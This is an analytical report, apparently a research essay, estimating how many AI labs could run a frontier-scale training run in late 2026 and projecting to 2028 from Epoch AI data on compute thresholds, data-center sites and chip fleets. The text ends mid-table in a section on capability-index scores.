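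There is even less evidence for 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that data on closed frontier models after early 2025 is limited. Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, charts the running maximum of Epoch AI's estimates up to August 2026 and warns that recent estimates can change. The size of the largest run of 2026 therefore has to be extrapolated, and there are at least two ways to do that.

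One way to set the bar is to assume that training compute keeps growing at its recent rate. For frontier language models, that rate has been about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The largest run a year after Grok 4 would then use 2 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The other estimate starts from OpenAI's compute spending, which its president testified would be about $50 billion in 2026. If half of that goes to research and development, and a tenth of that half to final training runs (both in line with OpenAI's past spending), final runs get $2.5 billion. At $2 per H100-hour, the price the Grok 4 estimate implies, that buys 1.25 billion hours, or about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% of the H100's peak 16-bit throughput. OpenAI releases several models a year, so its largest single run would be smaller than this total.

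The trend may also overstate what a leading model needs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that the largest models are not always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, although the largest runs grew fivefold every year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* makes the same point about Grok 4, which evaluators did not find markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

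A reasonable bar for late 2026 is therefore 10²⁷ FLOP. It is twice the estimate for Grok 4 and less than half of what the trend predicts. The true requirement could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

### Experiments, final runs and serving users

A company with exactly 325,000 H100e could train a frontier model in 90 days only if it already knew how to train the model and had no customers to serve. Before a final run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models they never release. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, calls such experiments essential before a developer commits to a long and costly run.

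OpenAI's spending in 2024 gives the best view of the proportions. Epoch AI combined figures that OpenAI had shown investors with its own estimates of what the released models cost to train:

| Use of computing power, OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, training data, unreleased models and other research | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
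| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

These figures are partly guesswork. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their numbers for the last quarter are projections. The $1 billion they list for research compute is one year's share of a cost spread over several years, and Epoch AI reached $2 billion by assuming two years. The $1.8 billion probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. But the final runs would have to cost several times the estimate to make up most of the research budget.

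Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI was unusual. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, had disclosed their research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The researchers estimated the FLOP of each company's released models, converted it to dollars, and compared the result with the disclosed spending:

| Developer | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
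|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one poorly documented video model, and it falls to about 12% without the company's video models. The percentages are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the operations performed, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

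In theory, a company that follows the leaders can skip many of their failed experiments and put more of its budget into the final run. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right. If it is, a bar based on what the leaders spend is too high for a follower that only wants to match them.

Serving users has since taken a larger share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025. By Epoch AI's calculation, Anthropic's compute spending that year was $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving, a split of about 60 to 40. Anthropic's prospectus puts serving at less than a third of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, so labs have not all moved in the same direction.

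Forecasters' estimates of the share of compute used for training vary widely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes that 40% of all AI compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and mentions an Epoch AI model that put training at 90% for 2024. OpenAI's 7% deserves more weight, at least for a leading lab, because it comes from financial documents.

### How much total capacity a lab needs

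The total follows from the share of its chips that a lab can give to one run:

total capacity = capacity for the run ÷ share of the lab's chips that the run can use

OpenAI's 7% is a share of a whole year's spending, but a run occupies its chips for only part of the year, so the figure doesn't belong in this formula. A lab that devotes half of its chips to a 90-day run uses only about 12% of its yearly chip-hours on it.

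Two past runs show what share of its capacity a developer can realistically devote to one training run. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 384,000 a year later. Assuming a constant growth rate, it had about 200,000 in mid-2024, when it was training GPT-4.5. That run used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, or 20 to 50% of the total. Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours of training would have occupied 57% of the 200,000 chips at Colossus for 90 days.

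| Share of chips used for the run | Total capacity needed for 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 million H100e |
| 20% | 1.6 million H100e |
| One third | 1 million H100e |
| 50% | 650,000 H100e |

For a lab with many users, a third of its chips is a reasonable middle value for a training run. If half of the chips are serving users, the run would take two-thirds of the remainder, leaving a sixth of all its chips for experiments for three months. xAI could use more than half of its chips in 2025 partly because it had fewer users to serve. A lab could also cut back on serving users during an important run, but it would lose revenue and might lose customers.

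By this estimate, a frontier developer needs about 1 million H100e in total, including about 325,000 in one connected cluster or at sites linked well enough to train together. The total matters even when the final training run is small. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks developing it took more compute overall, because OpenAI's annual spending on research compute had grown from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

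The leading developers can afford a training run that meets the bar. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP at the assumed efficiency takes about 700 million H100-hours, which costs $1.4 billion at $2 an hour. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026.

### Why the bar moves

Two trends pull in opposite directions. The largest runs keep growing, while the compute needed to reach any given level of capability keeps falling.

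GPT-5 illustrates the second trend. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, the later stages. Then they learned to improve models by doing much more reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Epoch AI estimates that with these methods, a model can reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold reduction is a rough figure based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

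A saving of this kind doesn't lower the bar for long. Once developers learn a method, they apply it to larger models, and the runs grow again. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs after GPT-5 for this reason. But a company with fixed capacity can still use the saving to build a better model each year, even as it falls further behind the leaders. Such a company might meet a bar set by last year's best model but not one set by this year's.

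A threshold fixed in FLOP or chips will therefore admit more companies every year. Kumar and Manning's historical data, which covers notable models with known training compute, shows the pattern:

| New models in the year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²³ FLOP | 7 | 20 | 25 |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 19 | 16 | 11 |

The first two rows rise as the frontier moves away from a fixed threshold, while the third falls. For later years, Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Their median forecast is 7 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, 17 in 2026 and 34 in 2028. Their median forecast for models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays between 14 and 16 a year. But the 90% range for that count in 2028 is 7 to 35, so the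 forecast of a stable count is much less certain than the medians suggest.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It projected the size of the largest run, assuming it would grow 4.6-fold each year, and then drew the other models from the historical distribution. It forecast about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. For 2030, its median forecast was 11 models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, with scenarios ranging from 3 to 56. A relative threshold can therefore also admit more companies if several keep pace with the leader.

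These are numbers of models, and one developer can release several. Kumar and Manning offer a rough way to estimate how many developers could have trained at the largest scale. If a year's largest training run uses half of all the compute used to train released models that year, at most two developers can have trained at that scale. If it uses a twentieth, up to 20 could have. GPT-3 used 46% of that compute in 2020, and the largest model of 2022 used 15%. They expect more developers at the largest scales in the coming years, which would lower the share further.

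### Three rules compared

An analyst can fix the bar at a number of chips, set it as a share of the largest cluster, or ask who could repeat last year's largest run in 90 days. For the last of these, Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours, divided by the 2,160 hours in 90 days, give:

246,000,000 ÷ 2,160 ≈ 114,000 H100e

The table compares the capacity each rule requires for the run itself. With a share of 22%, the second rule requires the same capacity as the first in late 2026.

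| Rule | Late 2026 | Late 2027 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size (10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days) | 325,000 H100e | 325,000 H100e | Admits more companies every year |
| 22% of the largest site | 325,000 H100e | About 1.1 million H100e, if the record keeps doubling every seven months | Depends on one owner's building plans |
| Last year's largest run, repeated in 90 days | 114,000 H100e | 230,000 to 325,000 H100e, if the largest run of 2026 was 10²⁷ FLOP | About a year behind the frontier |

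A fixed threshold is the easiest rule to apply and suits a count for a single date, but over several years it quickly becomes outdated. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the required chips would reach the threshold in a little over two years just by growing as fast as the world's stock, and by then the frontier would be far above the threshold. By December 2025, a single site could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs every month, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). A threshold set at GPT-4's size would by then have been little help in identifying who was near the frontier.

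Setting the bar at a share of the largest cluster avoids this, and Pilz and colleagues used such a rule for their dataset. Their 1% suited a survey of AI supercomputers but is far too low for frontier training, since 1% of Colossus 2 is less than 15,000 H100e. With a higher share, companies can drop out of the count just because someone else builds a larger site. On June 1, 2026, the largest site was Prometheus, and 22% of it was 167,000 H100e. Six months later, 22% of Colossus 2 was almost twice as much. The bar rose because SpaceX had added buildings, and it rents much of their capacity to competitors. Companies with capacity between the two figures would have dropped out even if no one had trained a larger model.

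The 90-day rule has the best foundation, because it is based on a training run that a developer has already done, and its bar rises only when runs grow. But it depends on an estimate of the largest run, which is getting harder to make, and any error in that estimate directly changes the bar. Also, a company that just meets the bar can match only last year's largest model. Because runs are growing fivefold a year, it would need about 570,000 H100e to match this year's in the same time.

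A count for late 2026 can use two thresholds, both of which assume that a lab can use a third of its chips for the run. A lab with about 1 million H100e could probably carry out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which makes it a contender at the current frontier. A lab with at least 340,000 H100e could repeat Grok 4's training run in 90 days, but a larger run would take longer or leave few chips for experiments and users. Both thresholds need revising every year. SpaceXAI's remaining share of Colossus 2 meets the lower threshold only if it is near the top of its estimated range.

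## A worked count for late 2026, with projections to 2028

Five AI data centers each held more than 750,000 H100e at the end of November 2026, and each had a different owner. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates. Google appears among the users of Colossus 2 because the chips it rents from SpaceX are probably there.

| Site | Owner | Users | Computing power | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Cursor, probably Google | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,246 MW |
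| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 H100e | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 H100e | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 H100e | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft | 769,000 H100e | 636 MW |

Colossus 2 is clearly first, but the order of the rest is much less certain. The last three are within 7% of one another, and Epoch AI's estimates for sites like these can easily be off by 30%.

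Abilene's second place depends on two buildings that nobody has confirmed are running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) lists eight buildings on the campus, each adding 103 MW and about 127,000 H100e. On September 10, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of them, totaling 764,000 H100e. He gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI counts them from November 1 because Building 8 looked in March much as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and Building 3 probably started running about seven months later. Without the last two buildings, Abilene would fall to fifth, just behind Fairwater Atlanta.

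First place also changes often. In Epoch AI's data, sites belonging to five owners held the record between August 2024 and May 2026. Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, held it first, with only 80,000 H100e. Colossus 1, New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus followed, and New Carlisle took the record three times as new buildings opened. Colossus 2 passed them all in the summer of 2026. A company's rank therefore depends partly on the month its latest building started up.

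A count of only the five largest sites leaves out most of the world's AI chips. Those five have 28% of the IT power at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, and the 99 cover less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

### Four ways to count

Ranking companies by all the chips they own gives a different order. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from its own TPUs. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.3 million and Oracle a little over 1 million. Epoch AI calculates that these five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies combined owned about 5%.

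Epoch AI also estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers use, whoever owns it:

| Developer | Capacity used, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 H100e | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 H100e | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 H100e | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 H100e | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
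| SpaceXAI | 615,000 H100e | 551,000 to 700,000 |

These figures cover research, training and inference. They leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI thinks those chips could add about a quarter to each total, but neither lab could use them for a training run, so leaving them out makes sense here. The table has no Chinese developers because Epoch AI began with the American industry, which its researchers know better (*AI Chip Users*, 2026).

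The next table compares the four counts. The first two columns cover late November 2026, and the last two cover the end of 2025.

| Rank | Owners of the largest sites | Users of those sites | Owners of the largest fleets | Labs by capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Cursor, probably Google | Google | OpenAI |
| 2 | Oracle | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google DeepMind |
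| 3 | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon | Anthropic |
| 4 | Meta | Meta | Meta | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| 5 | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft | Oracle | SpaceXAI |
| **Different names** | **5** | **7** | **5** | **5** |

Three of the four columns list five companies each, but not the same five. Meta is the only company in all four. Google has by far the largest fleet but none of the five largest sites. OpenAI and Anthropic appear only in counts of users, while Oracle and Amazon appear only in counts of owners.

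SpaceXAI's rank depends most on what is counted. It owns the largest site but none of the five largest fleets, and it was last among the labs at the end of 2025. It would be further behind today because it has since rented all of Colossus 1 and most of Colossus 2 to other companies.

### How the bar changes the number of labs

A lab that can give a third of its chips to one run needs about 1 million H100e to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. The number of labs above this threshold depends on that share and on where each lab's true capacity falls within its estimated range. The next table compares several thresholds with the December 2025 estimates.

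| Bar | Labs above it at the low end of their ranges | At the central estimate | At the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340,000 H100e (repeats Grok 4's run) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 650,000 H100e (half of the lab's chips) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 million H100e (a third) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1.6 million H100e (a fifth) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3.3 million H100e (a tenth) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the end of 2025, the count could therefore have been anywhere from zero to five. Meta missed the 1 million bar by 4,000 H100e at the central estimate, but that gap is meaningless because the range for Meta is more than 1 million H100e wide. The count is the same across the full range of estimates only at the lowest and highest bars, but the lowest is a year behind the frontier and no lab reaches the highest.

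The labs have grown a lot since then. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year, up from 1.9 GW for OpenAI and about 1.4 GW for Anthropic. If those figures are IT power and most of the chips are recent Nvidia models, each lab would have 6 to 7 million H100e. But forecasts are weak evidence of what is running now, so the count below starts from known sites, whose totals are minimums.

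### Applying the rule to late 2026

The rule for attributing a site counts chips for the company that can train its own models on them and has the use of them for at least three more months. For Anthropic, the steps are:

| Sites | Owner | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 H100e |
| Two campuses in Mississippi (Madison and Ridgeland) | Amazon | 380,000 H100e |
| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack | 293,000 H100e |
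| Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1.1 to 1.3 million H100e |
| **Total** | | **2.6 to 2.8 million H100e** |

The Mississippi figures date from June, when Epoch AI expected Madison to more than double by September. The Lake Mariner figure is from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a log of changes to its dataset. Anthropic may share Lake Mariner with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The SpaceX figure includes a rough conversion of Anthropic's October contract from dollars to chips. Even without the SpaceX chips and Lake Mariner, Anthropic would have about 1.2 million H100e at Amazon's three campuses.

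OpenAI has sole use of Abilene and a smaller Microsoft site, which together hold about 1.2 million H100e. OpenAI and Microsoft share three other Microsoft sites (the two Fairwater campuses and one in Goodyear, Arizona), which together hold about 1.4 million. OpenAI's total at known sites is therefore between 1.2 and 2.6 million H100e.

Google DeepMind's capacity is harder to estimate from individual sites, because Google can move work among many campuses. But the low end of its estimated range for December 2025 was already just over 1 million H100e, and Google has opened more buildings since.

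Meta has at least 1.2 million H100e at four sites: Prometheus and smaller campuses at Temple, Aiken and Los Lunas. It also uses its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show, and outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that this took about half of them. Meta had bought 2.3 million H100e by the end of 2025, and nearly all of those chips should be running by now. Half of that total would be 1.15 million. Meta therefore probably meets the threshold, but this is less certain than for the other three.

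SpaceXAI clears the lower bar only if it has kept close to the 370,000 H100e at the top of its range, and a smaller contract makes this less likely. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the startup Reflection AI agreed in June to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for GB300 chips. At the prices Anthropic and Google agreed to that month, the monthly payment would rent 45,000 to 100,000 H100e. If those chips are at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI has at most about 325,000 H100e left there. On the same assumptions, that is slightly too few to repeat Grok 4's training run.

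Microsoft and Amazon are the hardest companies to classify. Microsoft would need about a quarter of the 1.4 million H100e at the three sites it shares with OpenAI to clear the lower bar, and 70% to clear the higher one. It also has millions of H100e elsewhere, mostly for cloud customers. Epoch AI says it knows little about how much computing power either company uses for its own frontier models, and that the amount could be large.

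| Developer | Clears 340,000 H100e | Clears 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, even without SpaceX's chips |
| Meta | Yes | Probably |
| Microsoft | Possibly | Possibly |
| Amazon | Possibly | Possibly |
| SpaceXAI | Possibly | No |

By this rule, the best estimate is that four organizations could carry out a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in late 2026. Microsoft and Amazon could raise the total to six. At the lower bar, the total is between four and seven.

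Other rules of control give quite different totals:

| What the company must have | At least 340,000 H100e | At least 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of one site that large | 5 | 2 |
| Ownership of a fleet that large | 6 or more | 6 |
| The use of that much capacity | 4 to 7 | 4 to 6 |
| Either ownership or use | 8 or more | 8 |

The six owners with more than 1 million H100e are the five hyperscalers and SpaceXAI, whose two Colossus sites together hold 1.75 million. Adding OpenAI and Anthropic gives the total of eight in the last row.

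Only SpaceXAI and Oracle meet the strictest rule, which requires owning one site with 1 million H100e. The best estimate instead counts the fleet each organization uses. Neither company is among its four organizations, because SpaceXAI has rented out most of its site and Oracle has rented out all of Abilene.

Contracts could also change the total without any new chips. If SpaceX gave all its tenants notice, it could have the full 1.75 million H100e back by the summer of 2027. Anthropic would stay on the list because it would keep about 1.5 million elsewhere, and SpaceXAI would become the fifth name on it.

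### How earlier projections turned out

Projections for 2028 are useful only if earlier ones were roughly right. In June 2026, Epoch AI published projections for individual sites at specific dates, and five of those projections can now be compared with its later estimates.

| Site | June 2026 projection | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 820,000 H100e by late June | 818,000 H100e, reached in mid-October |
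| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million H100e by July 1 | 1.1 million H100e by mid-June, 1.475 million by late November |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million H100e by October 1 | 770,000 H100e in late November |
| Abilene | 1.0 million H100e by November 1 | 764,000 H100e confirmed in September, 1.019 million assumed from November 1 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 990,000 H100e by mid-November | Nothing running in late October |

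New Carlisle was almost four months late, and Prometheus barely grew in six months. Abilene is a poor test, even though it looks exactly on time, because the projection and the later estimate both rest on assumptions about how long the last buildings take. An earlier projection, from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* in the spring, put the campus's completion in the third quarter, but two of its eight buildings were still unfinished then.

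The largest error was at Cedar Rapids, where Epoch AI now expects 510,000 H100e at the end of December, about half of what it had projected for November. According to Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* (2026), an October satellite image showed the first three buildings with all their cooling equipment in place. Epoch AI counted none of them as running because the many cars and trucks parked outside suggested that crews were still preparing them.

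Colossus 2 made up for some of these delays. In June, Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100e and did not expect any site to be much larger than that until the second half of 2027. By the end of November, Colossus 2 was a third larger than projected. The five projections add up to 4.9 million H100e, and Epoch AI now counts 4.1 million, or 17% less. If Colossus 2 had only matched its projection, the shortfall would be 24%.

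None of these errors would have changed the best estimate, which is four organizations. Meta still has enough chips at other sites, and a few months' delay at New Carlisle made little difference to Anthropic's total. The errors matter more for a count by largest site, where the June projections would have included Meta at a threshold of 1 million H100e.

#### The "AI 2027" forecast of who would have the chips

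AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, came with projections of how many chips each company would buy. Adding the projected 2025 purchases to its figures for the end of 2024 gives fleet totals against which to check Epoch AI's estimates.

| | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 18 million H100e | 20.2 million sold, about 16 million running |
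| Google | 4.0 million H100e | 5.0 million H100e |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million H100e | Just under 3.5 million H100e |
| Meta | 2.7 million H100e | 2.3 million H100e |
| xAI | 1.5 million H100e | 0.6 million H100e |

The forecast was close for the world total and for Microsoft, and reasonably close for Google and Meta. It was badly wrong only for xAI. Its xAI figure came from an announcement of about $30 billion in spending on AI servers in 2025, while its figures for the other companies came from estimates of how much of their announced spending would go to AI servers.

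The forecast was also close for the leading AI company. It put that company's share of the world's computing power at 9%, or 1.6 million H100e, from July 2025 to February 2026. OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, just under 9% of all the chips sold.

The forecast assumed that xAI would keep using all the computing power it owned through 2027 and would have 12% of the world's total by then. But in 2026, a little over a year after the forecast appeared, xAI was renting its first large site to Anthropic. Missing this contract was the forecast's worst mistake about who would use the chips, though it predicted the number of chips fairly well.

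The forecast for China was also too high. It put the country's share of the world's computing power at a roughly steady level of about 12%, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips and foreign capacity that Chinese companies rent.

### Planned sites to 2028

The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months, according to a trend Epoch AI fitted to record-holding sites up to May 2026. Extended to the end of November, the trend gives about 1.45 million H100e, almost exactly the size of Colossus 2. But it rests on only about ten points, and each is an estimate. When Epoch AI varied the estimates at random within their expected errors, most of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

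If the trend continued, the largest site at the start of 2028 would hold about 5.3 million H100e. No planned site in Epoch AI's data reaches that by then. The largest planned sites with dates are:

| Site | Owner | User | Projected computing power | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | Google | Google DeepMind | 2.0 million H100e | October 2027 |
| Abilene expansion | Microsoft | Microsoft | 1.5 million H100e | November 2027 |
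| QTS Cedar Rapids | Possibly Meta | Possibly Meta | 2.25 million H100e | November 2027 |
| Hyperion | Meta | Meta | 3.7 million H100e | January 2028 |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI | 2.0 million H100e | January 2028 |
| New Carlisle, when complete | Amazon | Anthropic | 1.7 million H100e | March 2028 |
| Fort Wayne | Google | Google DeepMind | 1.4 million H100e | April 2028 |

All the figures except the one for Cedar Rapids date from June 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) describes another site, about 20 km from Abilene, which Oracle is to equip for OpenAI. It is projected to reach 3.6 million H100e, which would make it nearly as large as Hyperion.

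#### Why the projected sizes are uncertain

The sizes depend heavily on chips that have yet to arrive. Epoch AI expects the first phase at Cedar Rapids to provide about 1,140 H100e per megawatt, using current-generation Nvidia chips. It assumes the second phase will use the next generation, Rubin, and its figures imply about 2,540 H100e per megawatt. With current chips throughout, the finished site would hold about 1.3 million H100e instead of 2.25 million, and would be smaller than Colossus 2 is today.

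The site's power supply is also uncertain. A company connected to QTS, the developer, has asked for 616 MW, which matches the first phase, but the full plan needs more than twice that.

Epoch AI often revises its projections by large amounts. On October 30, it cut the figure for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.25 million H100e after changing the mix of chips it expected. It raised its projection for a separate site that Google is building in the same city. In June, it projected 310,000 H100e for May 2027, but by late July, Epoch AI's *Google Cedar Rapids* (2026) gave 816,000 for the same quarter.

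Projected completion dates also slip. In December 2025, Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to handle more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. That capacity, roughly 3.6 million H100e, is about ten times what Fairwater Atlanta had at the time. Epoch AI now expects the Wisconsin site to be complete in the second quarter of 2028. At 2,263 MW of IT power, it would be the largest site in the dataset.

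#### SpaceX's plans for 2027

SpaceX has announced the largest expansion of any company, and independent estimates of it differ widely. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that the company raised its 2027 target from 10 GW to about 13 GW. The three SemiAnalysis analysts found 3.6 GW under construction in early November and had identified sites for more than 9 GW. They think the full plan is possible, though no company has ever built so much so quickly.

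At the ratio for Colossus 2, 13 GW would provide about 15 million H100e, about as many as were running worldwide at the end of 2025. The 3.6 GW under construction would provide 4.2 million. Both estimates would be lower if the gigawatt figures include power for cooling, and higher if SpaceX installs Rubin chips.

The 3.6 GW is the better basis for a projection. Colossus 2 took 21 months to go from land clearing to 1.25 GW, and Musk has announced capacity there before the equipment to cool it was in place. But SpaceX builds faster than most of its competitors. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that one of the new buildings took about five months and expect another to take four.

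Even if SpaceX meets its target, other companies may use most of the new chips. The analysts expect SpaceX to become the world's largest AI cloud, and they think one planned site in Texas will be for outside customers. SpaceX would then lead a count of owners by a wide margin, but SpaceXAI's place in a count of users would depend on how many of the chips it kept for its own use.

#### Whether the plans add new names

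The planned sites would add two large owners to the count but no new users. G42 would own the chips at Stargate UAE, and the Japanese investment company SoftBank is to own the hardware at two American Stargate sites, in Ohio and in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI is the user of all three and would train models there.

Among users, Microsoft would change most clearly, from a possible contender to a definite one by the end of 2027. The planned expansion next to the present Abilene campus would have 1.5 million H100e for its use alone, so it would pass a threshold of 1 million without counting any site it shares with OpenAI. This assumes Microsoft would use the expansion for its own models and not for customers.

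New AI companies are much further behind. FutureSearch's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 0.7 GW for Thinking Machines Lab and 0.11 GW for Ineffable Intelligence. If those figures include cooling, Thinking Machines would have about 570,000 H100e with GB300 chips or 1.3 million with Rubin. Rubin is more likely because the company's largest agreement is with Nvidia, for at least a gigawatt of Rubin systems. FutureSearch expects how much of that gigawatt is running by then to depend on financing.

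Two other new companies, Safe Superintelligence and Discovery Loop, have well-known founders and receive computing power from Google. Neither has disclosed how much, so an outsider has no figure to add to the count.

If the threshold stays at 1 million H100e, Microsoft could therefore join the count in 2027, and perhaps Thinking Machines in 2028, under these plans. But training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a lab would need about 5 million H100e in late 2027, and about 25 million in late 2028, to match the position that 1 million gives it in late 2026. Thinking Machines would have at most about a twentieth of the 2028 figure.

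OpenAI will probably clear the higher bar in 2027. It expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts that year, and 12 GW of today's chips would be about 14 million H100e. Anthropic would clear it by the end of 2026 if it has the capacity forecasters expect. Google's fleet was already large enough at the end of 2025, though DeepMind used only about a third of it.

Meta's place in the count is less certain. Prometheus, Cedar Rapids and Hyperion would together give it about 6.7 million H100e by early 2028, if Meta is the customer at Cedar Rapids and Hyperion opens on time. Meta's AI lab would need three-quarters of that total to qualify.

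SpaceXAI could also exceed 5 million H100e, reaching nearly 6 million, if it finished the 3.6 GW under construction and took back the capacity it now rents out. It would give up billions of dollars a month in rental income.

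## Checking the count against released models

Four organizations, or perhaps six, have enough computing capacity to carry out a frontier training run in late 2026. In September, eight developers had released models that were near the frontier. Only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are in both groups.

### Three ways to count by models

#### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to pick out models that need extra rules, so regulators have a practical reason to know who has passed it. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level, in a list that ends in mid-2025. They come from 12 developers:

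- OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five.
- Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai have two each.
- Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia have one each.

Where developers disclosed a model's size and training data, or the hardware and training time, the researchers calculated its compute directly. For many other models, they estimated compute from benchmark scores. They used models with known compute to fit a curve relating score to compute on each benchmark, then read off the compute corresponding to the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

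The researchers tested this method by holding out models whose compute they knew and estimating that compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The error may be larger for GPT-4.5. Its benchmark scores imply 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI's later estimate, based on the size of the cluster, is two to nine times as high. The researchers could neither include nor rule out 22 models.

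The list is not an independent check on a capacity-based count, because companies with large clusters were more likely to get onto it. The researchers searched most thoroughly among developers "known to have access to enough AI hardware", and they included some models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro, partly because the developer had enough chips.

The threshold is also far below today's frontier. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 are the only models on the mid-2025 list that exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI describes Grok 3 as the first model in its data to do so, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

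#### Scores on a capability index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per AI model. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of AI models tested on several benchmarks, and good results on hard benchmarks count for more. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

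The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, which lets readers convert a gap in points into months. The table uses Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026.

| Developer | Best-scoring model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | Less than 1 |
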